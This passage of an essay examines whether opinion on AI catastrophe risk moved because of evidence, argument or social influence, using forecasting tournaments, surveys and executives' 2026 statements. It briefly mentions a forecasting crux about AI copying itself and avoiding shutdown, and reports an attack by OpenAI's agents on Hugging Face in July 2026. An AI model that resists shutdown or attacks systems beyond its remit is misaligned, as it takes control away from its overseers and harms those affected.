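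## Whether opinion followed evidence, argument or other people

Surveys show that opinions about AI changed, but they seldom show why. Someone who became more worried may have seen AI do something new, heard the case for worrying, or noticed that people they respected were worried. A group's average level of worry may also have risen because worried people joined it. These explanations predict slightly different things, so they can be tested, at least roughly.

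If evidence changed people's minds, opinion should have shifted after results that forecasters had considered unlikely, and the people who were most surprised should have shifted most. If arguments did, people who heard them should have moved more than similar people who did not, even without new AI results. If people followed elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or institutions that others use to form their own opinions, opinion should have moved after well-known people spoke, whether or not there was a new result. The average could also have changed through a composition effect, in which the mix of respondents changes but people who answer twice give the same answer both times.

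Evidence, argument and the influence of other people are rarely separate in real events. Hinton's departure from Google was a social cue, but he also offered an argument, and he was reacting to what models such as GPT-4 could do.

### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance of catastrophe is odds of 1 to 19. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming turns 1 to 19 into 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or about 9.5%.

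| How many times likelier the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 6.3 | 25% |
| 19 | 50% |

The first row applies to more AI news than it might seem. For example, if a machine is equally likely to win a mathematics medal whether or not AI stays under control in the future, the medal is no reason to change the 5%, however impressive it is.

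How far a result can raise someone's probability of catastrophe also depends on how much it surprised them. Their new probability cannot be higher than the old one divided by the chance they had given the result. Someone at 5% who thought a result 90% likely can go no higher than 5.6%. If they had thought it 10% likely, they could in principle go as high as 50%. A large change of mind after a result the person expected therefore probably has another cause.

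The same rule applies to other people's opinions. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks each colleague's conversion is 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ten colleagues who reached that view independently would justify raising the estimate to about 75%. If the same talk had persuaded all ten, they would count as little more than one, and the estimate should rise only to about 7%.

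### Months of paid argument

The 2022 forecasting tournament was the most ambitious test of whether argument changes minds. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

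The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. To adopt the experts' figure, a typical superforecaster would have had to treat what the experts told them as evidence about eight times as likely to arise if extinction was coming as if it was not. The superforecasters did not move that far, and the experts did not lower their estimates much. The tournament's first full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), called this failure to converge its most puzzling scientific question.

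In their later journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This is weak evidence on its own, since a person who sincerely expects danger in 2060 would do the same. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. That error is harder to explain by a sincere view about 2060, and it suggests that they were used to being around people who agreed with them.

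The superforecasters may have had the same problem. They were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, perhaps because they were a small social group that had spent years discussing forecasts together.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

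The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard. In the same weeks, the pause letter was in the news and Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, so neither months of reading nor warnings from well-known people changed this group's views much. The participants were picked for their strong disagreement, and such people are among the hardest to persuade.

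The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Averaging over both possible answers, the participants expected this question to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, though a surprising answer could close more. The institute points out that if one question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

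Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. Their deeper disagreement was about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

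The worried group was also more willing to rely on an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Another replied that this was probably true, but that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a bad sign. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on how well good forecasters understand AI, and their record on it turned out to be poor.

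### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. The survey asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded", and people chose one of seven ranges. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, so the average better describes how far the audience moved.

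*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the change down by how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
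| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if arguments change minds, since an argument is new only to people who haven't heard it. The fall among self-described experts is only two people out of ten, so it may be due to chance.

The survey had no control group that heard a different talk, however, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the argument, from pressure to agree with a speaker people had just heard, or from deference to an author on a stage at Harvard. Newcomers would be more open to all three influences. The speaker, Nate Soares, and the moderator, Greg Kestin, also wrote the study. Kestin did put counterarguments to Soares, which makes the evening a fairer test than a lecture. But the results include only about half of the roughly 180 people present, and another 40 answered the first survey but not the second. If some of those 40 were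 unimpressed, the true change was smaller.

The effect may not last. People who had already heard "a great deal" about these arguments arrived with estimates similar to the newcomers', when they should have arrived more worried if hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates. By the end of the evening, the newcomers were more worried than they were. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps people who keep reading also find the counterarguments. It could also be that newcomers come to a talk like this only if they are already unusually worried.

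Field ran the kind of comparison that was missing at Harvard and found that three warnings about technology changed AI experts' views no more than an ordinary Wired article did. Participants rated Stuart Russell's warning the most convincing text, but it did not measurably change their opinions. One participant, who wanted evidence much as the sceptics in the 2023 project did, dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

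### What forecasters failed to foresee

There has been plenty of evidence that AI is improving faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* checked the 2022 predictions that had come due by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same people had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not expect every technology to progress slowly.

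In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern over the following 18 months, including in his own forecasts. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and then just slightly. Anyone who had dismissed their predictions as marketing would have been further off about the pace. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year.

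A group of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter or followers of its publisher, did better in their predictions about 2025, which the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

| Result | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters, 2022) and 8.6% (experts, 2022) | Happened |
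| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Around 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| AI solves one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026 | 5% (top forecasters, summer 2026) | Happened |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's 421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
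| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" in 2025 | 30% (the same) | Happened |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% (the same) | About 0.6% |

Even if the worried newsletter readers were right about the pace, the data do not support concluding that they are probably right about the danger. Among those 421 people, the ones who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better than the ones who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate short-run forecasters were about as worried about long-run risks as everyone else.

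The olympiad medal was also less surprising by the time it came. Epoch AI argued that people learned little from it, because models already on the market could do part of the same exam. Given four attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved a medium-difficulty problem and earned much of the credit on two others. People who followed the field had been adjusting their views since 2022, so if opinion followed evidence, we would not expect it to jump suddenly in July 2025.

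Asking the same people twice gives better evidence that AI results changed minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel again about AI's importance by 2040, superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which is consistent with a response to evidence because they had underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament. They had moved by May 2026, well before AI executives began calling for a slower pace. Most changes were small, though, and 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

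Individuals have reported the same thing. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind within a year, once they were solving open mathematics problems and placing near the top of forecasting contests. He works with a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the contest results are public. His reversal, like the panel's, was about what AI can do.

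### Whether sooner means more dangerous

A person who held both median superforecaster views in 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the chance of the olympiad medal at 2.3%. By the limit described earlier, the medal could have raised that person's estimate of extinction to at most about 17%. But they had a reason to raise it only if the medal was more likely in a future that ends in extinction than in one that doesn't.

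After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Under the assumption, they gave 1% for human extinction by then. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore raised estimates three- or fourfold, and LEAP's experts later reported a similar effect when they compared rapid progress with slow. But a typical superforecaster who was certain of arrival by 2070 would still give only 1%, far below what the experts gave before the 2023 follow-up. To go higher, that forecaster would have to come to see such a system as more dangerous.

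The participants in the 2023 follow-up agreed. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. This helps explain how researchers could bring their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

Comparing the 2022 tournament with LEAP gives a rough check on whether experts' fears grew with AI's abilities. Experts in both estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The tournament's AI experts, who answered before ChatGPT's release, put it at 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that LEAP's experts put it slightly lower in mid-2026, at 10%, even when they assumed rapid progress. Only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and many of the tournament's experts had links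 to effective altruism, so the comparison mostly shows that the choice of experts can matter more than four years of major progress in AI.

Some results do bear on the danger itself. OpenAI's higher rating for weapons risks meant a model could give a novice real help in making a biological or similar weapon, which even the worried forecasters had thought unlikely for 2025. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the demonstration the sceptics had asked for in 2023. Evidence could also have shifted opinion the other way, because the worried group had said that several more years without such capabilities would reassure them.

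### Pressure to agree

In the 2023 follow-up, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views can be sensible, because a colleague who has studied the question may know something useful. It becomes conformity when people count the same opinion repeatedly, as in the example of the ten colleagues who had all heard one talk, or when they say what is comfortable in their group.

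People who worry about AI catastrophe have personal and financial reasons to stay worried. In the AI safety community, doubting the danger can mean doubting one's job and friendships. A commenter on the 2023 results said that safety researchers' belief is also flattering, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Company executives have a further motive, since alarm may help sell their products.

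The sceptics' incentives are just as real. Bengio thought his career and his belief in the value of his work had kept him from taking the danger seriously, and academics who remembered the AI winters had professional reasons to avoid anything that sounded like science fiction. The same commenter thought superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. They may have more to lose than that, because their reputations depend partly on not being carried away by dramatic stories, and their friends are often other superforecasters.

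Comparing what people sign with what they say anonymously can help reveal conformity. If concern about AI catastrophe mainly became more respectable, public statements should shift further than private answers, and among AI researchers they did. Leading researchers went from the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009 to signing a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, yet the median anonymous estimate of an extremely bad outcome was no higher in 2023 than in 2016. This evidence is only suggestive because the signers are not a random sample, but it fits the explanation that many researchers had always given the danger some weight and gradually found it easier to say so.

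### 2015, 2023 and 2026

The open letter of 2015 followed new evidence, a new argument and cues from prominent people. The evidence was progress in machine perception, which Bart Selman thought had changed his colleagues' mood. The argument was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the cues came from Musk and Hawking in the months just before the letter. But sceptics such as Etzioni and LeCun also signed, so the letter does not show that Bostrom's argument had persuaded the field.

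Nobody asked the same researchers about the danger before and after 2015. The median respondent to the 2016 survey had worked in the field for six years, so about half had arrived after the 2009 panel met. These newcomers could therefore account for much of the difference between that panel's scepticism and the more open attitudes of 2016. The strongest argument that other people influenced researchers is that the letter made safety research respectable, which changed what they could admit to working on.

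**ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023.** The strongest case that opinion followed evidence in this period comes from researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The forecast dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became much earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. AI Impacts' inclusion of more conferences in its survey did not cause the shift.

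Researchers' median estimate of the danger had not risen by the October 2023 survey, although Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies had all issued warnings by then. This contradicts the cue explanation, which predicts a rise. Argument does not explain researchers' views of the danger any better, since most of the arguments in those warnings were years old. Bengio's case shows how argument and evidence can depend on each other. He understood Russell's argument in 2019 but carried on as before until GPT-4 made it feel urgent.

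Among the American public, general unease about AI jumped between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and stayed high, but fear of extinction, the subject of the famous warnings, had faded by late 2024. The warnings may well explain the temporary fear, since their influence should fade as the news moves on. The lasting unease may well come from ordinary experience of AI, because people keep encountering it at work and at school.

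When Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026, he said that recent evidence had changed his position, and the year's mathematics results were surprising by the standard of earlier forecasts. But the timing of the statements suggests that people were influencing one another. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's resignation, and within another two days Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed slowing down. It is unlikely that each of them found decisive new evidence in the same 48 hours.

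The executives may have favored a slowdown earlier and waited until it was safe to say so. A chief executive risks looking weak to investors and rivals by asking for a slowdown alone, but not by joining three others. If they did wait, other people determined when they spoke, though the executives' own views may still have come from evidence. Most of them had feared a catastrophe for a decade, so the main change was in their stated policy.

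The clearest sign of social influence on the public's views is a political split. In YouGov's polls, liberals became much more concerned between 2023 and September 2026 that AI would end humanity, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more afraid. The two groups had been listening to different people, and by September 2026 Donald Trump was calling fears of AI exaggerated and opposing a slowdown. Some of the gap could also reflect a change in who identifies as liberal, if people who worry about AI have become more likely to do so.

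The LEAP panel offers the best chance of separating these causes. Its members estimated the likelihood of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. If the institute asks them again, comparing each person's two answers can rule out a composition effect. But the attack, the mathematics results and the executives' statements would all fall between the two surveys, so only the panellists' written reasons could show which of them affected the answers.
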